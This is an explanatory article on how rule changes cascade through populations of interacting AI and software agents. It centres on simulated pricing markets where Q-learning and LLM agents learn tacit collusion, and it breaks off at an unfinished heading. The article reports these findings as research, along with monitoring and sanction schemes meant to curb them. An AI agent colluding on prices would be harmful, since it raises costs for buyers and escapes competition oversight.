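# How one rule change spreads through populations of interacting AI agents

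## Rules, agents and the effects that pass between them

Software agents set prices in online shops, bid for advertising space, trade shares and buy computing power, often in markets where many of the other participants are also software. A marketplace, exchange, regulator or AI supplier can change how many agents behave at once by changing one rule, such as a fee, a quota, an auction format or a limit on price rises. Each agent responds to the new rule and then to the other agents' responses. The combined effect can be smaller or much larger than the first response, or it can appear in a part of the market that the rule did not cover. Most of the field evidence on these effects comes from trading bots and learning algorithms that are simpler than today's AI agents.

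In April 2012, for example, a change in Canadian regulatory fees put a charge on the messages that trading firms send to exchanges, chiefly quotes and cancellations. The charge fell mostly on high-frequency market makers, firms whose programs rapidly post offers to buy and sell and earn the bid-ask spread, the gap between the best price at which one can sell and the best price at which one can buy. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2012), in *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, found that trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30%, while spreads across the whole market widened by 13% and small investors paid effective spreads 9% larger than before. A later version of the study, *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (2013), puts the market-wide widening at 9% and finds no extra cost on small investors' market orders. The two versions disagree about who paid,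 but both find that the fee raised the cost of trading, an effect that a forecast of how many messages each firm would save would have missed.

The *rule-setter* is the body that can change a rule for all agents at once. An *agent* is software that chooses actions towards a goal and reacts to what it observes. Some agents follow fixed rules, such as "stay one cent below the cheapest rival", and others learn by trial and error which actions work best. An *LLM agent* uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to make decisions, and can take in a new rule as written text. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) expect AI agents to pursue the goals of the people or firms behind them with broad autonomy and little supervision, and to negotiate directly with one another.

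The *direct effect* of a rule change is how an agent's behaviour changes while all other agents stay as they were. *Coupling* means that one agent's best or actual behaviour depends on what other agents do or on a resource they share. Where agents are coupled, a direct effect sets off *second-order effects*, the further changes that come from agents reacting to each other's reactions. A chain of these is a *cascade* when it carries the change to agents or markets that the rule did not directly touch, or makes that change much larger. In Canada, the direct effect was the market makers' own cutback. The wider spread probably combines that cutback with everyone else's reactions, and the headline figure does not separate the two.

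The most familiar way agents affect one another is by competing for the same gain. If two sellers want the same buyer, a price cut by one changes the best price for the other. Agents can also imitate one another, and a shared model can have much the same result without any copying. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents with similar strategies and similar signals may all try to sell at the same moment. It adds that the problem could grow if a few leading models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. The last channel is a shared resource or supplier, such as network capacity or a quota on access to one AI model, where heavy use by some agents leaves less for the rest.

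### A small model of coupling

Let x be the average activity in a population of agents, for instance the number of messages that each sends per second, and suppose that each agent sets its activity by the rule

x = a − s·f + b·x

Here f is the fee, and a is the activity an agent would choose with no fee and no influence from others. An agent cuts its activity by s per unit of fee when the others' activity stays fixed, and the coupling strength b is how strongly it follows the others' average. Solving for x gives x = (a − s·f)/(1 − b), so raising the fee by one unit changes average activity by −s/(1 − b).

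If a fee rise directly lowers the average by 10 units and b = 0.5, the agents respond to that drop by cutting another 5, then 2.5, then 1.25 and so on, for a total fall of 20. At b = 0.8 the successive cuts are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and the total is 50. A negative b describes agents that do more when others do less, for example because they compete for limited capacity. At b = −0.5 the first fall of 10 frees some capacity, so the agents add back 5, then cut 2.5, and so on, ending about 6.7 below where they started.

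Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, derived the factor 1/(1 − b) for a general game in which each player's best action depends on what the others do. They proved that the whole group responds more than the individual exactly when b is positive, which economists call strategic complementarity. Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (2002), in *The Social Multiplier*, reached the same factor for large groups and tried to measure it among people. Their multiplier for crime was 1.7 across counties, 2.8 across states and 8.2 for the nation, which at face value implies a b of roughly 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. They did not necessarily believe that interactions were that strong, because people who resemble each other for other reasons also tend to live near each other, and this can look like influence in the data. Any study of software agents that share a maker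 or a source of data faces the same problem.

Large multipliers also require agents to react to each other's *actions*. Glaeser and colleagues show that if agents respond only to their neighbours' fixed traits, one reaction does not trigger another, and the multiplier is only 1 + b. At b = 0.8, that is 1.8 instead of 5.

An error in a forecaster's estimate of b matters more when b is high, because the formula curves upward. Mistaking a b of 0.1 for 0.2 raises the predicted total fall only from 11.1 to 12.5, while mistaking 0.8 for 0.9 doubles it from 50 to 100.

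Once b reaches 1, repeated adjustment no longer settles. At exactly 1, each round of reactions is as large as the one before, so activity keeps falling by 10 until it hits zero or somebody intervenes. Above 1, each round is larger than the last. The formula still gives an answer, such as a *rise* of 50 at b = 1.2, but it is useless because every round of adjustment takes the agents further from that balance point.

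In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon drove up the price of an out-of-print textbook on fruit flies by repeatedly repricing their copies against each other. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked the prices and described them in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's. Some hours later, the rival reset its own price to 1.270589 times the first seller's. The product of the two factors is about 1.268, so each full round raised both prices by some 27%. The more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day the first seller dropped its price to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and the other followed to $134.97. Both sellers were simple fixed-rule agents. Each rule was sensible enough by itself, but neither limited how high the price could go. Eisen never saw the programs and inferred them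 from the price ratios, which repeated to the sixth decimal.

### Thresholds, and why similar populations react differently

The model above has identical agents that adjust smoothly. Many decisions are all-or-nothing, though: a seller stays on a platform or leaves it, and a trading program runs or switches off. For such decisions, the distribution of dispositions across the population can matter more than the average. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, illustrated this with a riot. Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before he joins in. In a crowd of 100, one person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If the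 person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the cascade stops after one person.

The two crowds are the same by any ordinary measure. If their members were sellers deciding whether to leave a marketplace after a fee rise, instead of people deciding whether to riot, one marketplace would lose a single seller and the other would lose all of them. A survey of average attitudes to the fee would have found no difference between the two groups.

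The evenly spaced thresholds look contrived, so Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25. As he widened the spread, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. He also calculated that when crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, 51% of them produce one rioter or none, even though the population stays the same.

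*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) weakened this conclusion four decades later. Granovetter's people always act once the crowd reaches their threshold and never before. The later model lets them err occasionally, at an average rate of about 3% in one version, and lets them drop out after joining. Most of the unpredictability then vanishes, because someone who joins early by mistake can bring the crowd up to the next person's threshold. So the type of agent in the population matters. Programs that always give the same output for the same input are close to Granovetter's crowd, while agents that experiment, or language models whose answers vary from run to run, are closer to the crowd that makes errors.

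### Estimates from before the change

A rule-setter with good records could try to estimate s and b from past behaviour, but both numbers describe how agents behaved under the old rule. The economist Robert Lucas raised this objection, now called the Lucas critique, in 1976 against the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the equations of such a model consist of the decision rules of people and firms, which are best responses to the conditions they expect. A new policy changes those conditions, which changes the best responses and therefore the equations used to forecast the policy's effects.

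Lucas's example of inflation shows how a statistical relation can hold in past data and fail once a government bases policy on it. Suppliers see the price of their own good but not the general price level, so when all prices rise unexpectedly, they mistake part of the rise for higher demand and produce more. As long as average inflation stays steady, a statistician will find that higher inflation goes with higher output. But if a government then raises inflation permanently, it gets no lasting increase in output, because suppliers come to expect the higher rate. This problem did not show up in the model's short-term forecasting record, and Lucas held that such a record is no evidence that a model can evaluate policies.

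The critique applies to the three kinds of agent at different speeds. A fixed-rule program behaves the same way until its owner rewrites it, so old estimates may hold for a while and then fail abruptly. A learning agent changes its behaviour gradually as it receives new rewards. An LLM agent can read the announcement and change its behaviour before the rule takes effect.

Lucas thought that responses to a series of unexplained decisions are unpredictable, but that there is some hope of using past data to predict responses to a rule change that is fully discussed and understood. Stocker and Lehr are more pessimistic about AI agents that bargain with each other on platforms. They say the effects are impossible to forecast reliably and want systems that measure outcomes instead. Their reasons are that markets vary and that it is unclear whose interests an agent serves, but they give no examples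 of failed forecasts.

### Agents that learn from rewards

Experiments on pricing agents rely heavily on Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the value of each action and mostly picks the best. The estimates form a table with one entry for each combination of a state, meaning what the agent currently observes, and an action, such as a price. Each entry estimates the reward that will follow from taking that action in that state, with later rewards counting for less. After every move the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

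Q(state, action) ← Q(state, action) + α × [reward + γ × (best Q in the next state) − Q(state, action)]

The bracket measures how far the outcome differed from the estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent adds to its estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), which simulates a platform and its sellers, uses α = 0.12 and γ = 0.90. Suppose a seller's entry for some price is 50. It charges that price, earns 6, and reaches a state whose best entry is 52. The outcome is then worth 6 + 0.90 × 52 = 52.8, which is 2.8 above the entry, so the entry rises by 12% of 2.8, to about 50.3. The agents in that simulation at first pick a random action a quarter of the time, and this share falls to a minimum of 2% after about 5,000 rounds.

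After a rule change, an agent's Q-table is still full of values learned under the old rule. With α at 0.12, an old value loses half its weight after five or six updates. But the agent updates the entries for prices it has abandoned only when it makes one of its rare random moves, so it can take a long time to discover that the new rule has made one of those prices profitable. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) judges Q-learning too slow to learn in live markets. The same paper cites a finding by Calzolari and Hanspach that 27% of companies selling repricing tools report using self-learning software, a broader category than Q-learning.

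*Tacit collusion* means keeping prices above the competitive level, or bids below it, without agreement or communication. Q-learning agents have repeatedly learned to do this in simulated markets. The usual explanation is that the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, but *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) disputes this.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that a single agent's estimates converge on the correct values if it keeps trying every action in every state. The proof assumes that the agent's environment works the same way throughout. This assumption fails when several agents learn at once, because each is part of the others' environment. Hammond and colleagues note that the same update rule can then make the agents cycle endlessly.

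Hammond and colleagues count cycles among what they call destabilising dynamics. They treat a population of adaptive agents as a dynamical system, in which the agents' strategies change over time according to equations given by their learning algorithms. Such a system may settle, but it may also run away in a feedback loop, where each output becomes the next input. They give the 2010 flash crash in US shares as the best-known case. The system may also become chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start lead to entirely different paths. Theoretical work suggests that chaos becomes the norm in some kinds of game as the number of agents grows.

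Phase transitions, in which a small outside change tips the whole system into a different pattern, are more directly relevant to a rule-setter. Granovetter's jump from six rioters to nearly 100 has this form. Among learning agents, a change in how often they experiment can alter the number of stable outcomes in a game. Agents also perform badly when other agents stop behaving as they did in training, so one group's adaptation to a new rule can worsen the performance of another group that the rule does not cover.

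Most of the evidence for this comes from small, abstract games with simple algorithms, and Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaos among leading AI systems when they wrote in early 2025. The rules they suggest to regulators would act on the coupling between agents: forced pauses, limits on the size and frequency of learning updates, staggered model updates, or a cap on how many agents may interact.

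### Natural experiments and control groups

Rule-setters rarely run controlled trials, so researchers look for *natural experiments*, which are real changes that affect some participants or periods and not others. Researchers estimate the effect of a change by comparing the affected with the unaffected. The unaffected participants serve as the control group, which approximates what would have happened to the rest without the change. The Canadian fee is a natural experiment because it affected high-frequency market makers far more than other traders.

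Coupling makes it misleading to compare agents that have a new rule with agents that don't. In the model above, suppose b = 0.8 and a marketplace charges a random half of its agents a new fee, which directly reduces each charged agent's activity by 10. Average activity falls by 25. The agents without the fee cut back by 20 because the others have, and the agents with the fee cut back by 30. The difference between the groups is 10, which is only the direct effect. A manager who took it for the full effect would expect activity to fall by 10 if every agent were charged, but it would fall by 50.

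Glaeser and colleagues give the same warning about geography. If cities influence one another, a study of cities will miss that influence and understate the effect of a national policy. Comparing a whole market that has the new rule with one that does not comes closer to the full effect, as long as agents in one market do not trade with, copy or supply those in the other.

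## Marketplace rules and AI pricing agents in experiments

Researchers built almost all the agents in this section and ran them in simulated markets, so it is clear which software set the prices. The early experiments used Q-learning and the recent ones use LLM agents. The rules usually come from a marketplace that decides which sellers its buyers see, or from a regulator that wants to stop tacit collusion.

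### How high prices hold without an agreement

Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per period when both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it takes most of the buyers and earns 18 that period. The other seller then cuts its price too, and from then on both earn only 4 per period. The price war punishes the seller that undercut, whereas keeping the price high would have been rewarded with a steady 10. The sellers don't need to communicate, because each can see the other's prices.

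Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor γ, the weight on future profit. Keeping the price high is worth 10 + 10γ + 10γ² + ..., or 10/(1 − γ). Undercutting is worth 18 now and 4 in every later period. So the high price holds if

10/(1 − γ) ≥ 18 + 4γ/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to γ ≥ 8/14, or about 0.57. More generally, the lowest discount factor that supports the high price is

(profit from undercutting − profit at the high price) / (profit from undercutting − profit in the price war)

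If the marketplace changes its ranking to send more visitors to the cheapest seller, and this raises the one-off profit from undercutting to 24, the minimum discount factor needed to keep prices high rises to 14/20, or 0.70. Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.6 could keep their prices high under the old ranking but not under the new one, while two sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 could do so under both. Pricing software probably has a high discount factor, because a program that reprices every few minutes waits only minutes for the next period's profit.

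The new ranking may also make the price war worse. If both sellers compete harder for the top position and their price-war profit drops from 4 to 0, the requirement falls to 14/24, or 0.58, which is almost where it started. The rule directly increases the temptation to undercut, while the harsher punishment comes from how the sellers react to each other. In that case, a marketplace operator who considered only the direct effect would greatly overestimate the new ranking's effect.

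### Q-learning sellers

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two Q-learning sellers in a simulated market for similar but not identical products. Each seller could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous period's prices. The programs were not instructed to cooperate, could not communicate and had no knowledge of the market. Even so, they earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would earn over two competing sellers. If one seller cut its price, the other responded by temporarily cutting its own, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

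High prices alone do not prove collusion in the economists' sense, because badly trained programs may not have learned that a lower price would earn them more. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested what happened when punishment could not work. Sellers without any memory of past prices made only modest extra profits. At a discount factor of 0.35, too low to sustain full collusion in this market, extra profit fell from over 80% of a monopolist's extra profit to 16%. Both results fit the retaliation account that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute. However, extra profit crept up again at still lower discount factors, which does not fit that account. Calvano and colleagues attribute this rise to a side effect on the speed of learning.

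The experiment showed what Q-learning agents can learn in principle, but they learned slowly. At typical settings, the sellers took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour, although prices began to rise much earlier.

Many other learning algorithms do not collude. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven of them in every combination. The products were identical and the cheaper seller won every sale, which makes high prices harder to sustain than in Calvano's market. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings were near the competitive price.

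### Steering buyers to cheaper sellers

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied whether a marketplace can break up this kind of collusion by changing which sellers it displays. The detailed results below come from their 2020 working paper of the same name. Amazon's "buy box" is a real example of such a rule. It presents one seller of a product as the default choice, largely based on price, and that seller may get 80% or more of the demand for the product, according to Johnson and colleagues.

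Under the simpler of their two rules, *price-directed prominence*, each buyer sees only the cheapest sellers. In theory, competing sellers then cut their prices to cost, and buyers are better off despite having less choice, as long as the marketplace shows them more than about 37% of the sellers. If the sellers are patient enough to keep colluding, buyers are worse off, because the collusive price doesn't fall enough to make up for the smaller choice.

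*Dynamic price-directed prominence* also protects a seller that has cut its price. The cheapest seller wins the display slot and keeps it as long as it does not raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Rivals can no longer punish it by undercutting it slightly. In the worked example, a protected undercutter might earn 10 or more in every later period instead of 4. Undercutting would be profitable at any discount factor, so sellers could not sustain the high price.

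Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on two Q-learning sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 and a cost of 1 per unit. They ran each setting 1,000 times, ending each run once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. Without steering, sellers of fairly distinct products charged 1.68 on average, roughly halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the fully collusive price of 1.93. Sellers of close substitutes charged even more, 1.74, although the competitive price was only 1.10. The marketplace then showed one seller to some buyers and both sellers to the rest. In the table below, consumer surplus is the value buyers get beyond what they pay. The dynamic rows give the setting that was best for buyers.

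| Rule | Products | Buyers shown one seller | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-directed prominence | Distinct | 100% | −7% | −7% |
| Price-directed prominence | Close substitutes | 100% | −8% | +35% |
| Dynamic version | Distinct | 96% | −18% | +25% |
| Dynamic version | Close substitutes | 99% | −15% | +75% |

Strengthening the rule did not always increase its effect. For close substitutes, simple steering at first raised prices, which began to fall only once the marketplace steered about a third of the buyers. Dynamic steering lost much of its benefit when it covered every buyer. A seller without the display slot then sold nothing at a wide range of prices, so it could not learn from its profits which price to try next.

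The dynamic version worked better when the sellers' software was told who held the slot. The original programs received only the previous period's prices. When Johnson and colleagues added the slot-holder's identity, the best gain in consumer surplus for distinct products rose from 25% to 50%. They conclude that a marketplace may want to explain such a rule to the firms that design the algorithms. This agrees with Lucas's view that responses to a rule are easier to predict when people understand it.

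The outcome also varied with the settings of the sellers' pricing agents, which a marketplace would not normally know. Johnson and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, with 70% of buyers steered. For distinct products, simple steering raised consumer surplus in only 13% of the combinations, while dynamic steering did so in 68%. With three sellers instead of two, the figures were 0% and 98%.

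A marketplace that takes a percentage of sales may have little reason to adopt either rule, since both lowered revenue per shopper in these simulations. It would break even only if better deals attracted more shoppers. Under the dynamic version, the number of shoppers would have to grow by about 2% for every 1% gain in consumer surplus if the products were distinct, and by 0.3% if they were close substitutes.

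Johnson and colleagues designed their rules by hand. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) had the platform learn a buy-box rule meant to prevent collusive pricing. Other common marketplace features can push prices up. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that learning algorithms set higher prices when a platform personalises its search rankings, because a price cut then improves a product's position less. In simulations by Hickok (2024), average consumer surplus fell by 31% when a platform used its private demand data to recommend prices to sellers with pricing algorithms.

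### Language models as sellers

An LLM agent starts with what it has learned from text, so it does not need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice. In work first circulated in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw its costs and the last 100 periods of prices and sales, and wrote short plans to read in later periods. The agents reliably reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods.

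The wording of the prompt strongly affected prices. Both versions told the agent to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion or retaliation. One stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profitability, while the other encouraged exploration and noted that undercutting the competitor sells more units. The profitability prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level.

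Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war helps keep prices up. They rewound finished simulations, replaced an agent's plans with text expressing concern about price wars, and reran the market from that point. Prices rose significantly. This test is better evidence than the agents' written reasoning alone, because a model's stated reasons may not drive its choices.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same effect, but of a different size. With the profitability prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, 29% ended above the competitive price and none above the monopoly price.

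The information an agent receives and how often it acts can affect prices as much as its prompt does. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using an LLM to set prices. In the first, agents saw the full price history, including their rivals' prices, and chose a new price every period. These agents could keep prices high even for identical products. In the second, agents received a summary of their own past profits and decided every 25 periods how often to charge each price. When two of these agents competed, their prices moved towards the competitive level.

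A marketplace controls part of this design through the data it gives sellers. Calvano and colleagues point out that Amazon's programming interface lets sellers look up the current and past prices of any product. Limiting that access might weaken collusion, but it would also make it harder for honest sellers to match a rival's lower price. Bichler and colleagues changed several features at once, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of price data.

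### Written prohibitions, sanctions and new entrants

A regulator's simplest option is to tell the agents not to collude. *Institutional AI*, by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), compares that option with no governance and with enforced sanctions. In each simulated market, two LLM agents repeatedly decided how much of each of two products to make. Firms in this setting usually collude by dividing the market, with each concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each form of governance.

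The written prohibition was a fixed text in each agent's prompt that forbade collusion and market division. Under enforcement, a monitoring program checked public data on quantities, prices and market shares for signs of collusion. An offending firm first received a warning, then a fine and finally a suspension, but it could earn back its good standing. Every round, each agent also received a notice of its current status and the penalties it faced.

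Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0, for no evidence of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion. Without governance, the average score was 3.1, and half the runs showed severe collusion. The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion. With enforcement, the average score fell to 1.8 and the share of severe runs fell to 5.6%.

For the sanctions to deter collusion, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size must at least equal the gain from colluding. In the worked example, collusion brings each seller 10 per period instead of 4, a gain of 6. If the regulator catches a colluding seller in a quarter of all periods, each penalty must be at least 24.

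The score measures how far the firms specialise and how concentrated each product's market is, and the monitor also looks for signs of market division. But two firms could raise prices by cutting output equally across both products, which would change neither measure. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect a shift to forms of collusion that the score does not detect.

Garra's experiments used prices directly and gave a similar ranking. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but some stayed above the competitive level. Expected damages, which reduced the agents' simulated profits, brought prices close to that level even with the profitability prompt. The difference between the two prompts was then no longer statistically significant.

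The damages are based on economist Joseph Harrington's model of a cartel that risks detection. In this model, a fixed fine does not change the price the cartel eventually settles on, because the fine is the same regardless of the overcharge. Damages that grow with the overcharge make each further price increase more expensive for the cartel.

The strongest effect in Garra's tests came from adding an active seller to the market. This pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for a market with such an entrant under both prompts. All the tests used a single model, so the ranking of the three measures is more informative than the exact size of their effects.

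### Pricing tools that marketplaces supply

Marketplaces and software firms also influence prices through the tools they offer sellers. Most of these tools run fixed rules that the seller enters in a form. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, asked human participants to build such rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial ones. Two participants' rules then competed for a simulated buy box over 50 periods, setting whole-number prices from 2 to 10.

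The dashboard varied between groups. Some participants saw a warning about price wars, some could consult an LLM, and others could choose from ready-made strategies. Most of these features raised prices. Average prices were highest when the dashboard offered a ready-made tit-for-tat strategy, which matches a rival's price. Advice from the LLM did not raise them further. Participants mainly started at higher prices and chose more forgiving rules, while prices changed little over the 50 periods.

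Hillenbrand and colleagues calculated that the dashboard allowed 67,068 strategies and that every price from 2 to 10 could be a stable outcome. When many prices are stable, a small hint can determine which one the sellers reach, and a marketplace that earns a commission on sales has a reason to hint at a high one.

Hillenbrand and colleagues then let LLMs fill in the same dashboard. Models that reason at length before answering often chose tit-for-tat and reached substantially higher prices than the human participants. Models without this ability more often chose to undercut, and their prices were low. Prices in a marketplace could therefore rise without any change to its dashboard, as sellers let more capable models fill it in.

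### When the sellers use different agents

Most of these experiments paired identical agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) changed one feature at a time in markets of LLM agents running on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They set an agent's patience by telling it the period over which to maximise profit.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
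|---|---|
| Two patient LLM agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted LLM agent | 10% |
| One LLM agent with more data on rivals' prices, one with less | 7% |
| One patient LLM agent and one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient LLM agent and one Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller LLM agent, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient LLM agents | 36% |
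| Four patient LLM agents | 11% |
| Five patient LLM agents | 3% |

The reward and punishment mechanism explains most of these results. A short-sighted seller undercuts even a patient rival because it gives little weight to the later price war. A seller that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot reliably detect undercutting, so its threat to punish is weak. LLM agents tried to establish cooperation through price signals, but Q-learning agents did not respond to them. When the models differed in size, the motive and the means to punish remained. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed.

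The figure for three sellers is surprising, since more competitors should make collusion harder. This may be partly because the competitive price falls when sellers join, so the same price is further above it. In the standard version of this market, a full monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four. But Keppo and colleagues also found that three agents could reach higher prices in absolute terms, though they took longer to do so.

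*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether models from different vendors clash in the same way as patient and short-sighted sellers, using the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 periods. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn, Gemini 72%, DeepSeek 24% and GPT none. The GPT agents captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away, not because they competed harder than the others.

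Overall, collusion was not significantly weaker in mixed markets than in single-model markets, but it depended on which models were present. Gemini opened with the highest prices, and markets that included it were more collusive than their members' single-model markets would suggest. Claude opened lower and followed its rivals down, which made mixed markets less collusive. Two GPT agents among the four were enough to stop any market from settling. Only the market with one agent of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. According to Lee, the tests for *Institutional AI* also found about as much collusion in mixed pairs as in same-model pairs.

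Gemini raised prices in Lee's markets, but DeepSeek earned the largest share of the profit in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini's partners priced a few cents below it, and once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new price cut only about one time in five. A regulator that held the price leader responsible would therefore take no action against the seller that gained most.

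Keppo's and Lee's findings are compatible if the difference that matters is in the sellers' goals or information, rather than in which company made their models. But differences in information do not always lower prices. Bichler and colleagues had an agent with the full price history compete against one that could not see its rival's prices. The better-informed agent held a high price, the other learned to sell just below it, and both prices could stay well above cost. The better-informed agent sometimes cut its price briefly to win back buyers, then returned to the high price.

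### From simulated markets to real ones

LLM agents have begun to set real prices. Keppo and colleagues mention that Delta Air Lines uses generative AI for some domestic fares, and that Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small shop. They consider these uses too recent to have produced large-scale public data. Hillenbrand and colleagues note that simple rule-based tools are still far more common in online retail than self-learning ones. The findings on sellers' dashboards therefore apply to more of today's marketplaces than those on markets made up entirely of LLM agents.

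The simulated markets leave out several things that limit real sellers. Most have two to four sellers and keep out newcomers, although high profits would normally attract them. Garra's entrant and Keppo's five-seller market suggest that restricting the number of sellers in this way makes collusion look easier than it often is. Costs usually stay constant, and the agents' owners never step in, whereas a real seller that kept losing buyers to a cheaper rival would change its prompt or replace the software.

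Other features of the experiments could make them understate the problem. Lee used the cheapest models with as little reasoning as the providers allowed, while Hillenbrand and colleagues found the highest prices among models that reason. Competitors in real markets may also buy the same tool from one vendor or use the same data source, which would remove some of the differences that disrupted collusion in Keppo's tests. Lee's prompt could have the opposite effect, because it was a shortened form of the profitability prompt, which had produced the higher prices in the GPT-4 experiment.

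The direction of the effect can also change when sellers make decisions beyond price. Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao studied nearly 2,400 product searches on Amazon, with data on more than 2 million products. PYMNTS's *AI Pricing Isn't the Enemy Consumers Think It Is* reports their finding that prices fall in categories where algorithmic pricing is widespread and shoppers compare few options. Their explanation is that the algorithms also learn to bid less for advertising space, which lowers sellers' costs and therefore prices. This is also tacit collusion, but at the expense of whoever sells the advertising. Q-learning bidders in simulated auctions behave similarly. The study compares product categories and does not follow a change of rule, so other differences between the categories could account for part of the result.

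The experiments are therefore a better guide to which features of a rule matter than to how far prices will move. Protection for sellers that cut prices worked better than a simple reward for being cheapest, and penalties that affected profits worked better than instructions. Both results follow from the mechanism of reward and punishment and do not depend on one particular model. How far prices move depends on the sellers and their software, so a marketplace would have to measure it on its own site. Some real markets, such as German petrol stations with pricing software, resemble the simulations in having a few local sellers, nearly identical products and visible prices.

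## Germany's limit of one petrol price rise a day, 2026

On 1 April 2026, Germany began limiting petrol stations to one price rise a day, at noon. Stations can still cut prices at any time. Many probably let software set their prices, but researchers have only inferred this from price patterns, and the main evidence dates from before LLM agents. The agents in this section are therefore fixed-rule programs or learning algorithms that nobody outside the companies has directly observed.

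### Price cycles and pricing software

Germany has about 15,000 petrol stations, and six companies account for 84% of sales. Since 2013, stations have had to report price changes almost immediately to a register at the Federal Cartel Office, the competition authority, and the public can see the prices in comparison apps. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) is the first study of the noon rule and uses data from this register. It notes that prices once went through one cycle a day, but by early 2026 they went through seven or eight, and stations changed their prices more than 20 times a day.

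Each cycle is a sharp rise followed by a series of small cuts. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle, and Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 that it can arise even when costs stay constant. Suppose two stations face each other across a road, break even at €1.70 a litre and both charge €1.80. One drops to €1.79 and takes most of the passing drivers, so the other drops to €1.78, and the cuts continue. Near €1.70, another cut gains nothing. Both stations would like a higher price, but each wants the other to move first, because a station that raises its price alone loses customers. Eventually one jumps back to €1.80, the other follows to €1.79, and the cutting starts again. At eight cycles a day, each cycle lasts about three hours.

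Pricing software became widely available to German stations around 2017, but there is no public record of who bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from price data. They tested each station for a sudden, lasting change in how often it changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to rivals, and counted it as an adopter if at least two of these shifted at about the same time. Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so they used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station itself had adopted it.

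In the 2020 working paper, adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations shared a local market, margins did not change if one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. In the published version, margins in three-station markets also rose only when all three had adopted. Better demand prediction alone should also have helped stations without rivals, so the result points to weaker competition. The rise took about a year to appear, which would fit algorithms slowly learning not to undercut each other. The inference is the weak point, since a new manager or a new company-wide pricing policy could leave similar traces.

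### Easier search or easier coordination

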